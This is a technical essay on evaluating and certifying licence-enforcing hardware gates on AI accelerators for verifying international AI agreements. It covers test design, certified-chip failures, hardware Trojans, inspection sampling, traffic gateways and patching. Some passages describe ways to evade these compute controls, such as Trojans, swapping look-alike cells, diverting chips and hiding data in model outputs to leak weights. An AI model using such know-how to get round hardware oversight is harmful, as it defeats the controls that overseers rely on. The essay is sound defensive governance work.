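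A better test changes one thing at a time. Five parts of an LM-1 licence have to be right: the device ID, the random number, the licence number, the allowance and the signatures. The laboratory should submit one correct licence, which the module must accept, and five licences with exactly one error each, which it must refuse. If the module accepts the correct licence, the set-up works, so each refusal must be due to the single error.

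Since each of the five parts can be right or wrong, there are 2^5 = 32 combinations. One has no errors and five have a single error. The other 26 have two or more errors and can reveal mistakes in how the checks interact. Patel notes that standard tests usually miss such mistakes because they check one requirement at a time.

Four of the five single-error licences need valid signatures, and no controller should lend a laboratory its real signing keys. The developer can instead build test modules that trust a separate set of keys. The laboratory then has to confirm that the shipping version differs from the test modules only in the keys it trusts.

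Patel recommends that devices report why they refuse something. LM-1 could log a code such as "wrong device ID" and encrypt it before sending it to the controller, since detailed error messages might help an owner forge a licence. The laboratory would still need the single-error tests, because the code comes from the firmware under test and could be wrong.

### Random numbers and erased keys

LM-1's random numbers protect it against reused licences, so the laboratory has to examine where they come from. The laboratory needs raw samples from the noise source, because later processing can make bad samples look random. NIST's SP 800-90B specifies at least a million consecutive samples.

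Patel describes three obstacles to obtaining raw samples, all in the class of cryptographic failures (E5). The company that designed the noise source may refuse to document it. The shipping firmware may be unable to output raw samples. The device may also be unable to store enough samples, in which case the laboratory has to write scripts to move them off in pieces.

A gate's developer should plan a raw output before finishing the chip, since adding one later could require a redesign. The output should be read-only, and the device should never use exported samples to make keys. The manufacturer should permanently close the output and the other test features before shipment.

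The laboratory also has to show that the device key is gone after a tamper response. Flash memory spreads its writes over many cells to reduce wear, so an old copy of the key may survive after the firmware has overwritten it. In DSC-iTC's test, the laboratory searches the memory for the key before erasure, to confirm that the method can find it, and searches again afterwards for the key and any fragments of it.

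### Searching for weaknesses

Evaluators can follow a list for functional tests but not for finding unknown flaws, so the results of that search depend on their skill and the time they have left. Patel finds that buyers imagine a much deeper search than most evaluations include (E7).

DSC-iTC's manual shows how shallow the search can be at VAN.1. Evaluators look up the product and its components in public vulnerability databases. The group has added no suspected weaknesses of its own and considers ideas from the evaluators unnecessary, so an evaluator who wants to pursue an idea has to consult the certification body. The manual also requires no further tools, because the profile covers only a device that someone finds switched off and that no attacker has accessed before, whereas a gate's owner has the device for years.

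The manual's tests for resistance to physical attack also cover less than the name suggests. The evaluator moves the temperature and supply voltage outside their normal ranges and checks that the device responds as documented without revealing a secret. None of the listed tests involves opening the device, so passing them would provide no evidence that a gate's enclosure works.

At VAN.5, LM-1's evaluators would devise their own attacks, try them on spare boards and score each one. The module would fail if any successful attack scored 24 or less. Since the depth of the search still depends on time and skill, the controller should specify a minimum number of person-weeks and require specialists in each relevant field, such as chip analysis and radio sensing.

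### What the report leaves out

The laboratory records its evidence in an evaluation technical report, which the scheme reviews. The scheme publishes the security target and a shorter certification report, but not the technical report.

Under DSC-iTC's rules, the public account of the vulnerability analysis contains only the identifiers of known flaws found in the search and a statement that the evaluators examined them. A flaw may stay in the product if the developer, the evaluator and the certification body agree that exploiting it requires more than Basic attack potential, and it then appears only in the internal report. A gate's owner may easily be able to exploit such a flaw, so a controller should insist on reading the internal report before accepting a device.

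### How certified products have fared

Researchers have found serious flaws in certified products. The table gives five cases.

| Case | Certified product | Kind of flaw | Time unnoticed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Infineon smart-card chips, including BSI-DSZ-CC-0758-2012 | Weak generation of RSA keys | At least 5 years | Attackers could work out private keys, including those on Estonian identity cards |
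| TPM-Fail | STMicroelectronics security chip for computers, ANSSI-CC-2018/41 | Signing times depended on the key | At least 1 year | Private signing keys could leak |
| Minerva | Athena IDProtect smart card, ANSSI-CC-2012/23 | Signing times depended on the key | At least 7 years | Private signing keys could leak |
| EUCLEAK | Infineon security chips, with about 80 evaluations | Signing leaked information about the key | 14 years | Someone with physical access could copy keys from devices such as YubiKeys |
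| PIN-entry device | A payment terminal | Poorly protected internal connection | Unknown | Researchers defeated it with household items |

The periods for ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva run from the year of the certificate to the year of the public vulnerability record, using the years Janovsky and colleagues give. The flaws may be older. Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK in 2024. Patel reports that the people who had to rely on the payment terminal's certification report were not allowed to see it.

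ROCA shows how hard it can be to find out which products a flaw affects. In June 2017 an Austrian notice to EU members named two certified products. The Estonian identity card was not one of them because it used a different certified chip, though one with the same faulty software library. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with the card. Whoever controls a gate should therefore have a list of its every component, including the versions of its software libraries, before anyone finds a flaw.

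Minerva probably arose from the way one certified product used another. The card contained a separately certified cryptographic toolbox, which had both secure functions and faster ones that weren't protected against this kind of leak. The card's developer apparently used the faster ones by mistake. If a gate reuses a certified root of trust, the laboratory should check that the gate meets the conditions for use in that root of trust's certificate.

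Shared components also spread flaws. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) traced references among 5,394 certified products, using a machine-learning model to distinguish reused components from earlier versions of the same product. About 62% of smart cards reused another certified product. The most widely reused product, on which 77 others depended directly or indirectly, was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw. If many manufacturers built gates around one certified chip, a flaw in that chip could open every gate.

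### Do higher levels help?

The sec-certs project has also looked for a link between certification and vulnerabilities in general. Janovsky and colleagues collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and matched the products by name and version to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. In a sample of 100 certificates that they checked by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

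The study found known vulnerabilities in 362 products, about 7% of the total. About 59% of these vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. Products that underwent a higher level of vulnerability analysis tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.34, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The number of vulnerabilities was barely related to the level of analysis (−0.08).

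This is modest evidence that deeper evaluation helps. It could also mean that developers seek high levels mainly for simpler products, which would have less severe flaws anyway. Most importantly, Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of these statistics, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. A gate is more like a smart card than a firewall or an operating system, so the correlations may not apply to it.

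### The case for certification

Many embarrassing flaws fall outside a certificate's narrow claim, which is a good defense of certification when a buyer has misread the certificate. It does not excuse ROCA, because the developers of the affected chips claimed resistance to attackers with High attack potential.

A better defence of certification is that the public sees only the flaws that evaluators missed. Under DSC-iTC's rules, a product can't pass until its developer fixes every flaw that an attacker with Basic potential could exploit. Vulnerability databases don't list these repairs, and there seems to be no public count of them, so nobody can say how many flaws certification prevents.

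Comparisons with other products are also inconclusive. Janovsky and colleagues found that certified products have much the same kinds of weakness as open-source software, but did not compare how often these occur. The timing leaks behind TPM-Fail and Minerva also affected several cryptographic libraries, so they were not unique to certified chips. Vendors had never claimed that the confidential-computing products broken by cheap physical attacks in 2025 would resist such attacks. An evaluation that included physical attacks might have exposed the weakness before the products were sold.

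### Who pays the laboratory

The developer normally chooses the laboratory and pays it. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019), which draws on interviews with 18 experts, describes the common criticism that developers can pick whichever laboratory is cheapest, fastest or least thorough. The danger is greatest in the search for weaknesses, where the evaluator decides how hard to look.

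For gates, a small levy on each accelerator could fund the evaluation instead. The controller should not choose the laboratory alone, because it may care more about whether owners can escape the gate than about whether the gate can spy on them. The controller could choose one laboratory to look for ways around the gate, and the owners could choose another to look for back doors.

Involving evaluators earlier would also help. Patel traces most failures to decisions that developers made long before the evaluation, such as which noise source to license. Ferreira and colleagues write that evaluators in aviation examine software at four stages of its development. However, an evaluator who advises on a design may later have to judge their own advice.

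### What rival states would need

A state that distrusts the manufacturer's government will probably distrust that government's laboratories too. The two states could hold a joint evaluation, in which laboratories from both sides test randomly chosen samples of the same device. But a state's laboratory might find a way around the gate and keep it secret so that the state can use it on its own chips.

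Suppose each laboratory has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the other. The chance that at least one finds it is then 84%. If one laboratory conceals what it finds, the chance that the flaw is disclosed falls to 60%. Concealment is risky, though, because the other side may find the same flaw and publish or exploit it.

The two sides also need a way to settle disputes over whether a flaw exists. Under DSC-iTC's rules, the certification body decides when the developer and evaluator disagree, but rival states share no such body. They could instead agree that either side may block approval by demonstrating a working attack in front of the other, since a demonstration is hard to dispute.

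The design matters as much as the laboratory. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial designs to fall short because their makers planned for weaker attackers and rushed to sell them. They suggest building on seL4, an open-source operating-system kernel, as well as OpenTitan and Caliptra. With an open-source design, either side can examine it in its own laboratory without asking the manufacturer for documents.

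If the two sides still cannot agree, Aarne and Petrie propose that each supply its own security processor. The device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. Each side would have less to evaluate, but both would still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. Either side could also stop accelerators by making its own processor give a different output.

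Published reports would let other states check the result. Janovsky and colleagues observe that laboratories usually keep their methods, tools and results confidential, so nobody else can repeat the tests. They recommend automating at least some tests and publishing the outcomes. Published reports can also help attackers. Researchers who attacked the chip in a Google security key used public certification reports to find similar products that were easier to study. For gates, the laboratories could publish their functional tests in full and share unresolved weaknesses only with the parties to the agreement.

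### Formal verification

Tests cover only the cases that a laboratory tries. Suppose the laboratory cuts LM-1's power at 1,000 random moments and no licence counts twice. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% per cut, so an owner who cut the power 1,000 times might gain up to three free licences on average. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a design has a given property, and the proof covers every case in its model.

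The module accepts a licence only if the licence's number, m, is greater than the last number it recorded, n. It records m before it adds the allowance, so from then on n is at least m and the module cannot accept the same licence again. A power cut between the two steps loses the allowance but cannot double it. This is the main argument for LM-1, and proof software can check that the reasoning holds for every possible sequence of licences and power cuts.

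The proof assumes that the memory keeps n and that the circuits compare the numbers correctly. An owner who can disturb either one may still reuse a licence. The proof also doesn't show that the finished firmware and circuits follow the design. Janovsky and colleagues cite earlier work that found that Common Criteria requires formal verification of the specification at high assurance levels, but not of the implementation.

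A proof also covers only the properties that its author thought to state. Keys vulnerable to ROCA still worked as RSA keys, so a proof that they produced valid signatures would have succeeded. A proof about outputs alone would have missed the timing leaks behind TPM-Fail and Minerva, although a more detailed model can include timing.

Aarne and Petrie consider firmware and processor logic well suited to verification, but physical defences much less so. LM-1's developer could therefore verify the licence rules by proof and let the laboratory spend more of its time attacking the enclosure, the connection to the accelerator and the circuits that stop it. Even a complete proof of the design would not show that the factory had built that design.

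## Checking manufactured and installed devices

A certificate covers a design and the samples a laboratory examined, but a data centre may contain 100,000 other devices, each of which has passed through factories, warehouses and perhaps a repair shop. To check whether these devices match the certified design, an inspector needs a record of each one's history and must physically examine some of them to verify the records.

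### From the factory to the data centre

Most chip designers don't own a factory. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, describes how the owner of a design may send it to an outside design house, which produces a layout file for a foundry. The foundry uses the file to make masks, the patterned plates from which it prints the chip's layers. Anyone who alters the file before the masks are made therefore alters every chip printed from them.

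| Stage | Main risk | Record or check |
|---|---|---|
| Handover to the foundry | Someone changes the layout file | The designer signs the file's fingerprint, and the foundry checks it before making masks |
| Fabrication | The foundry uses an altered mask or makes extra chips | A log of masks, and a count of dies (individual chips) made, passed and scrapped |
| Packaging | Someone substitutes a die or leaves out the gate | Serial numbers of all dies in each package, and random samples for scanning |
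| Key insertion | Someone copies a device key or registers a spare one | A signed register with one public key per finished device |
| Shipping | Someone swaps or opens a device | Seal numbers, and a fresh attestation on arrival |
| Installation | The device goes elsewhere, or its gate is not connected | Location, seals, and a test that the accelerator refuses to run without a licence |
| Repair | A working device leaves the site as "broken" | Serial numbers of old and new parts, and return of the failed device |
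| Disposal | The owner keeps a device that the records list as destroyed | Destruction in front of an inspector |

A working die that the factory records as scrap could end up in an unregistered accelerator. SemiWiki's *Semiconductor Hardware Security Assurance* lists reconciling scrap with the die count among its manufacturing integrity measures. If a batch contains 6,000 dies and 4,800 pass, inspectors should see 1,200 destroyed. The number of registered keys should equal the number of finished devices, so that no owner has a spare key for faking attestations.

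Someone could also divert accelerators before they receive their gates. Petrie and Aarne note that this is harder if the guarantee processor and the accelerator are on the same silicon, because the same mask prints both. A gate added after manufacture may need extra supply-chain security.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories as highly feasible within a year. Monitoring is easier because there are so few factories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. Secretly changing a mask would also be risky. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker, Kulp and colleagues, for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), that such a change needs several layers of approval,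 so many people at the company would normally know of it. This offers less protection if a government has ordered the company to cooperate.

### Hidden changes to a circuit

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits, and it can be tiny. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) replaced two standard cells (the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip) in a processor design for a 28-nanometre process. This removed the barrier between ordinary programs and protected system software. They did not manufacture the altered processor. A similar change to hardware that checks licences might make it accept every licence. Laboratory tests with faulty licences would expose that change, but probably not a Trojan that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal.

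The most direct check is to take a chip apart, photograph its layers with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023) reports a test of this method on four chips. The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files and tried to find the differences. They found every change in the 90, 65 and 40 nm chips but missed three in the 28 nm chip. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

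Dorschel and colleagues analysed the same images with a better method and missed none of the changes. But they also compared cells that the original test had not swapped, and found pairs that look identical but do different things. They found five such pairs at 28 nm, one at 40 nm, one at 90 nm and none at 65 nm. An attacker who knows these pairs can swap one cell for the other without changing the image, so the overall detection rate is a poor guide to whether the method would catch a competent attacker. A gate's developer should look for identical pairs before manufacture and keep them out of the design, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have very little effect on chip area or speed. More expensive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs. A malicious foundry could also change the chemical treatment of the silicon, which ordinary images may not show.

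Current accelerators use much finer processes than 28 nm, and there appear to be no published detection rates for them. This is a good reason to put the gate on a separate chip made with an older process. LM-1's security processor could be a 65 nm chip, although the circuits that stop the accelerator would still be on the accelerator. Designers also can't rely on a layout that leaves no room for a Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers tried to harden 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

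Scanning destroys the chip and takes expensive equipment and many hours of work. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by removing a different number of layers from each of several copies, or by scanning only the security module. A small module also produces fewer false alarms. At the Bochum rate, a signature checker with 9,000 logic gates would produce about three, while an entire H100 could produce millions. But the inspector has to trace the module's connections to the rest of the chip, because a perfect copy of an open-source root of trust could be a decoy that controls nothing. The design also needs its own review for back doors, because a scan can only show that the chip matches the design.

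Ilhan and colleagues propose tiers of assurance, with the most thorough checks for the most critical chips. A gate would presumably be in the top tier. X-rays could in theory check every chip without destroying any, but Dorschel and colleagues report that getting enough detail so far requires a particle accelerator.

Reprogrammable logic, such as an FPGA, makes a targeted Trojan harder to plant because the foundry does not know which part of the chip will check licences. But an FPGA is larger and slower than a fixed circuit for the same job, so it is better suited to checking licences than to observing all of an accelerator's traffic. A Trojan in the part that loads the configuration could still affect the chip however its logic is arranged, and the inspector has to check the configuration on each device as well as the chip.

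Processors from different makers can also check one another, as in the two-processor device that Aarne and Petrie propose for rival states. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest running the same computation on devices from different suppliers. Adding processors makes collusion harder but failures more common. If a gate needs three processors to agree and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year, about 3% of gates would stop working that year. Requiring only two of the three to agree would reduce this to 0.03%, but two makers could then collude to open the gate. Neither arrangement would detect a processor that leaks a key while giving correct answers, or a mistake in a design that the processors share.

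### How many devices to inspect

The formula for random recomputation also applies to inspecting devices. If a fraction f of the devices is altered, the chance that n random inspections find at least one altered device is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 95% chance requires 299 inspections if 1% of the devices are altered, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

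Destructively scanning 299 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the price of a 100,000-device fleet, excluding the cost of the scans themselves. Scanning 2,995 would cost $90 million. A sensible plan would check seals and attestations on thousands of devices and take far fewer apart. A handful of scans can be enough to find an altered mask, since every chip made from it has the same change, but the larger samples are needed to find changes to individual devices.

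The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses devices at random from the whole fleet. If the owner bars inspectors from 5% of the racks to protect trade secrets, every altered device could be in those racks. The owner should first commit to a list of all devices and their locations. The owner and the inspector can then each commit to a secret random number, reveal it, and combine the two numbers to select the sample, so that neither controls the choice. Seals or cameras must prevent device swaps between selection and inspection. If a selected device is missing, the inspector should count it as a failed inspection.

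Inspectors can also miss alterations. If an inspector recognises an altered device with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^n. When d is 50%, finding an alteration present in 1% of devices takes 598 inspections instead of 299. This assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of success. But an owner would probably make the same change to every altered device, and if the change swaps two cells that look identical, the inspector could scan the whole fleet without finding it.

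Sampling declared devices also gives inspectors no information about undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified the facilities housing only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the problem from growing, but finding existing chips would still depend on declarations, sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

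Random inspection works worst when a violation needs only a few devices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If an inspector applied the same limit to altered devices, 17 altered H100s in a fleet of 100,000 would be a violation, and a 95% chance of finding at least one of them would take about 16,000 random inspections. A thief of model weights may need only one altered device, and a 95% chance of finding it would take 95,000 inspections.

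### Equipment that both sides trust

Nuclear inspectors have long had to work in buildings that belong to the state they are checking. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing several of their methods. Inspectors could use tamper-evident cameras and compare a data centre with its plans during construction to check that it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Representatives of the host would accompany the inspectors throughout, as they do in nuclear arms control.

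The host may fear that an inspector's camera contains a transmitter, and the inspector may fear that the host has altered the camera to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues recommend a simple, open design that both sides have examined, and strict limits on what the equipment can send. The host could take apart a random sample and watch the manufacture of the rest. If two of 20 cameras contain a transmitter and the host dismantles 10 at random, it has a 76% chance of finding at least one transmitter. The installed cameras need tamper-evident cases and regular checks to reassure the inspector.

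Checking a camera is much easier than checking an accelerator, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. An inspector beside the rack can notice some kinds of tampering as they happen, but cannot see what the chips are computing.

### Checking the traffic instead of the chips

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and upcoming AI chips will be robust. If those features could not be fixed, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices that observe the chips from outside could avoid this expense. Each side could get its devices from suppliers it trusts, and the designers could put security before speed.

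One option is to record traffic between the chips. This reveals a lot about a job, but a single recorder could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Recorders on the fastest links would also require changes to proprietary hardware.

The fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues propose is instead a gateway at the data centre's connection to the outside. It works as follows:

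1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that the owner and the inspector generate together.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It computes fingerprints of the packets' contents and sends only these to the inspector.
4. The inspector later selects fingerprints at random. The owner supplies the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation without showing the data to the inspector.

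Each side supplies the parts of the gateway that it relies on. Optical splitters, which copy a light signal without any computation, let the other side check what those parts send, so no processor in the gateway has to be trusted by both sides.

If an agreement only needs to verify past use, this would remove much of the certification burden. The accelerators would not need certified gates, device keys or individual enclosures, and nobody would have to scan them for Trojans. Evaluators could concentrate on the gateways, the secure facility and the physical monitoring that ensures there are no other outside connections.

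The gateway is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it needs practical tests and attacks by specialists. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The largest known leak is in the answers that AI models send to customers. An owner can hide data in these answers, using the small differences that any check by recomputation has to tolerate. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap.

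The gateway is meant to stop the results of a forbidden job from leaving the data centre unnoticed. Unlike a gate, it cannot directly prevent the job from running. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to cut power to the whole facility from a single point, which needs no trusted chip but also stops permitted jobs.

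## Keeping a certificate valid after changes

Inspectors can compare a gate with its certified design only while both have the same firmware, and gates will need new firmware as long as people find flaws in them. A certificate covers one exact version, so even a patch that makes a gate safer leaves it running a version that no laboratory has evaluated. This will happen often, given that most of the known vulnerabilities in the sec-certs study became public after certification.

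### An urgent fix

Suppose LM-1, the invented licence-checking module, has a certificate for firmware 1.0. A researcher then publishes a flaw in its parser, the code that reads a licence's fields. Certain malformed licences make the module skip the signature check. The developer has a corrected version, 1.1, within a week.

If the controller makes version 1.1 compulsory, no gate will be running the configuration that the laboratory tested. If it waits for a new certificate, owners can write their own licences until it is issued. Customers of an ordinary product can each choose which risk to take, but here the controller has to choose for everyone, because a hostile owner would stay on version 1.0 and point to its certificate.

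NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats unvalidated cryptography as no protection at all. Applied strictly, this rule perversely ranks a patched module awaiting validation below a validated, unpatched one with a known vulnerability. But in its advice on vulnerabilities, NIST generally favours fixing a known risk quickly and then seeking an expedited validation. It leaves the decision to the organisation using the module, which knows its own risks better.

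LM-1's controller should follow the same order. Because the flaw is public, version 1.1 should go out as soon as it has passed basic tests. If only the developer and the controller knew of the flaw, another week or two of testing might be worthwhile, since releasing the patch could show owners what was wrong with version 1.0. In either case, the controller must add version 1.1's fingerprint to its approved list. If the list contains only certified versions, every gate that installs the fix will fail attestation.

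### Procedures for changed products

The Common Criteria procedure for changed products is called assurance continuity. For a minor change, the developer writes an impact analysis to describe what changed and argue that the earlier results still hold. If the certification scheme agrees, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. For a major change, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results where it can. Extending a certificate does not involve a new search for weaknesses, so a certificate may cover this month's firmware even though the last search was three years ago. Extensions are also often too slow for urgent fixes, as Patel points out.

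ISO/IEC TS 9569, a technical specification from 2023, extends Common Criteria to cover patching. During the first evaluation, the laboratory examines both the mechanism that installs patches and the developer's process for writing, testing and releasing them. This suits a gate well, because the laboratory can agree on the release tests before an urgent patch is needed. But a sound process can still produce a bad patch, and each certification scheme decides how far to rely on the process.

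The EU regulation that set up EUCC in 2024 limits certificates to five years and allows a patching procedure of this kind. Once the certification body approves the procedure, the developer may release patches under it but must act on each one within five working days. If a patch affects only parts outside the target of evaluation, the developer reports it to the certification body and the certificate stays the same. If it makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it. A patch for a critical vulnerability needs a re-evaluation, but the developer may install it on customers' devices before the re-evaluation is finished. LM-1's parser fix would fall into this last group.

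NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lists many routes for certifying a changed module, including separate ones for updates that don't affect security, fixes for published vulnerabilities, and changes to the physical enclosure, as well as full submission. According to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), under the older FIPS 140-2, NIST waived its fee for a patch if the vulnerability was on the official public list, and the certificate kept its original expiry date. If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts had changed, the module needed the equivalent of a new validation. A percentage is a poor guide for hardware that controls access to compute, since deleting one line of code could remove the signature check.

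New software can reach users long before it is validated. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Version 3.5 came out with quantum-resistant algorithms in April 2025, and its FIPS certificate followed about 19 months later, in November 2026. Companies that build OpenSSL into their products then had to package and test the validated version.

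The government's queue explains only part of such delays. According to sec-certs, a module from Intel spent at least 341 days in the process, 250 of them waiting for a review. The other 91 days went on the review and on resolving comments, so the process would have taken about three months even without the queue. Expedited updates should be faster, but a controller's design should not depend on a patched version being certified before the controller's current licences run out.

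### The end of FIPS 140-2

Certificates can also lose their status when the product has not changed. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate to move to the "historical" list on 22 September 2026. NIST had set out the timetable by June 2021, so vendors had more than five years to prepare. Nvidia's H100 is unaffected because it entered testing in 2024, two years after NIST stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2.

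According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, US agencies should not put modules with historical certificates into new systems, but they may buy them for existing systems and decide whether to keep using them based on their own risk assessment. If a certificate is revoked, agencies must stop using the module.

FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, told organisations with no validated replacement ready to choose between moving early to a module still in validation and staying with the historical one. They have to record either choice as a risk. LM-1's dilemma was the same, but it was caused by a flaw rather than a scheduled date.

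If accelerators had been built to stop when their gate's certificate became historical, a change of standard could have shut down a whole fleet on one day, even if no one had found a weakness. A gate should therefore never read its own certificate's status. A gate's certificate can also become historical early if the gate depends on another module whose certificate expires first. For example, a gate certified until 2032 that relies on a root of trust certified until 2029 would lose its active status in 2029.

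### Drift in the field

Patel's class E9 covers two ways a certified product can come to differ from what the laboratory tested. The developer can release new versions, and operators can change settings, for example by enabling an old algorithm for one customer or forgetting to reverse a temporary change made during repairs. The certificate stays the same in both cases, and Patel finds that nobody is responsible for watching for these changes.

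A gate with no settings for the owner to weaken avoids much of the second kind of drift, but its surroundings still change. The coolant may run hotter than in the tests after technicians replace a pump. The tamper sensors' battery ages. A manufacturer may switch to a cheaper sensor when the original goes out of production. The controller may start issuing 90-day licences to sites for which the evaluation assumed 30-day ones.

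Attestation cannot detect a change of supplier for the same type of sensor, so the manufacturer must report changes of parts and inspectors must check for them. Patel also recommends instructions that state which updates preserve the evaluated configuration. For a gate, the controller should publish a current list of versions and hardware revisions with their certificate status. The list is needed because, as Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University points out in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), a buyer cannot tell from an evaluation document whether the certificate is still active.

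### Clauses for a gate

A specification can settle most of these questions before the first patch. Clauses for LM-1 might read as follows, with illustrative figures:

The controller may change usage limits within the range the laboratory tested, and may replace a signing key by the tested procedure, without new testing, provided the firmware stays identical. Before installation, every new firmware version shall pass tests of all 32 combinations of correct and incorrect licence fields, 1,000 power cuts, an attempted return to the previous version, a stop of the accelerator, and an update to a later version. An emergency patch needs signatures from four of the five signers, like any other update, and may run for 90 days while the laboratory evaluates it. The signers may extend this period once, by another 90 days. The certificate lapses after five years, or sooner if the period for an emergency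 patch ends without a satisfactory evaluation or an attack scoring 24 points or less has gone unfixed for 60 days after its discovery. A lapse does not by itself stop any accelerator.

The release tests need not delay an urgent fix by much if they run on many boards at once. At one minute each, 1,000 power cuts take about 17 hours on one board but 50 minutes on 20. The tests include a trial update because a version that cannot install the next one may be impossible to repair remotely.

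Changes to hardware need their own lists of tests. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* includes a table of tests to repeat for different hardware modules that share a certificate. A gate's specification could likewise require new timing tests whenever the manufacturer changes an oscillator, and new drilling tests whenever it changes the mesh.

Under the emergency clause, a patch can be installed with less evidence than usual, but it still needs the same number of signatures. If two signers were enough, anyone who wanted to insert a back door would call it an emergency patch. The laboratory chosen by the owners should also see the source code before release. Because a dishonest laboratory could leak the flaw being patched, this preview should last a day or two, not weeks.

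### Three changes

| Change | What it affects | Checks needed | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected parser | One part of the firmware | Release tests first, then a laboratory evaluation within 90 days | Extended to version 1.1 |
| New signing authority in place of an old one | A stored public key | Audit of how the authority protects its private key | Unchanged |
| New rule about workloads | The security claims and possibly the boundary | Full evaluation of the rule and the data it relies on | New certificate |

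The parser fix may change only a few lines, but every licence passes through them. The laboratory should test the fix with many malformed licences as well as the one that exposed the flaw. The developer can limit the paperwork by keeping the parser outside the FIPS module and giving that module its own firmware file. If that file's fingerprint has not changed, the FIPS certificate still applies and only the Common Criteria certificate needs attention.

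Replacing one signing authority with another does not change LM-1's code, and the laboratory has already tested the replacement procedure. The risk comes from the new authority's staff and equipment. Adding a sixth authority makes the system easier to compromise if a licence still needs only three signatures. If each authority independently has a 5% chance of being captured, the chance that an attacker controls at least three rises from 0.12% to 0.22%. The security target specifies three of five signatures, so adding a sixth authority requires a new evaluation even if the code can already handle six.

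A new authority might also want a different signature scheme. That would change the gate's cryptography, and there are few validated products to choose from. In December 2026, Hurst counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records, of which only 14 covered the ML-DSA signature scheme.

The third change might be a rule that no job may use more than 1,000 accelerators without special permission. LM-1 checks licences and counts clock cycles, so it cannot detect which accelerators are working together. The rule would need new data, new tests for jobs disguised as several smaller ones, and probably a larger boundary. Lowering the limit to 800 later could be a routine change if the laboratory had tested that range. Retraining a model that classifies workloads could not be routine, because the new model may behave differently on any job.

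The new rule could first run in a mode that reports violations without blocking anything, to show how often it wrongly flags legitimate jobs. Before that, the laboratory would still have to confirm that the added code cannot interfere with the licence checker.

### When a certificate is withdrawn

A regulator who learns that a gate no longer works may want to shut down every chip with that gate. At an assumed rental price of $2 per accelerator per hour, stopping 100,000 accelerators costs $4.8 million a day. The shutdown may also achieve little, because if the flaw lets owners bypass the gate, an order sent through the gate stops only the chips of owners who haven't used the flaw.

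The response should depend on why the certificate ended:

| Reason | New devices | Installed devices |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate expired or the standard changed | End sales after a notice period | Keep running, with a new search for weaknesses |
| An update can fix the flaw | Sell only with the fix | Issue short licences until the fix is in place |
| The flaw is permanent, but using it takes costly work on each chip | Stop sales | Keep running with more inspections, and replace gates during repairs |
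| The flaw is permanent and cheap to use | Stop sales | Add controls outside the chip at once, and replace the gates in the largest clusters first |
| The gate can spy on its owner | Stop sales | Let owners disconnect it from the network and receive licences by courier |

Controls outside the chip would go to the largest clusters first, because a broken gate in a small office matters much less. These controls could include resident inspectors, power readings, and gateways that record a data centre's traffic. If the owner of a large cluster refuses them, cutting power to that site is more reasonable than stopping everyone's accelerators.

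While investigating, the certifier may need a milder measure than withdrawing the certificate. The 2024 EUCC regulation lets a certification body suspend a certificate for up to 42 days. During the suspension, the regulator could halt new sales but let installed chips keep running on short licences.

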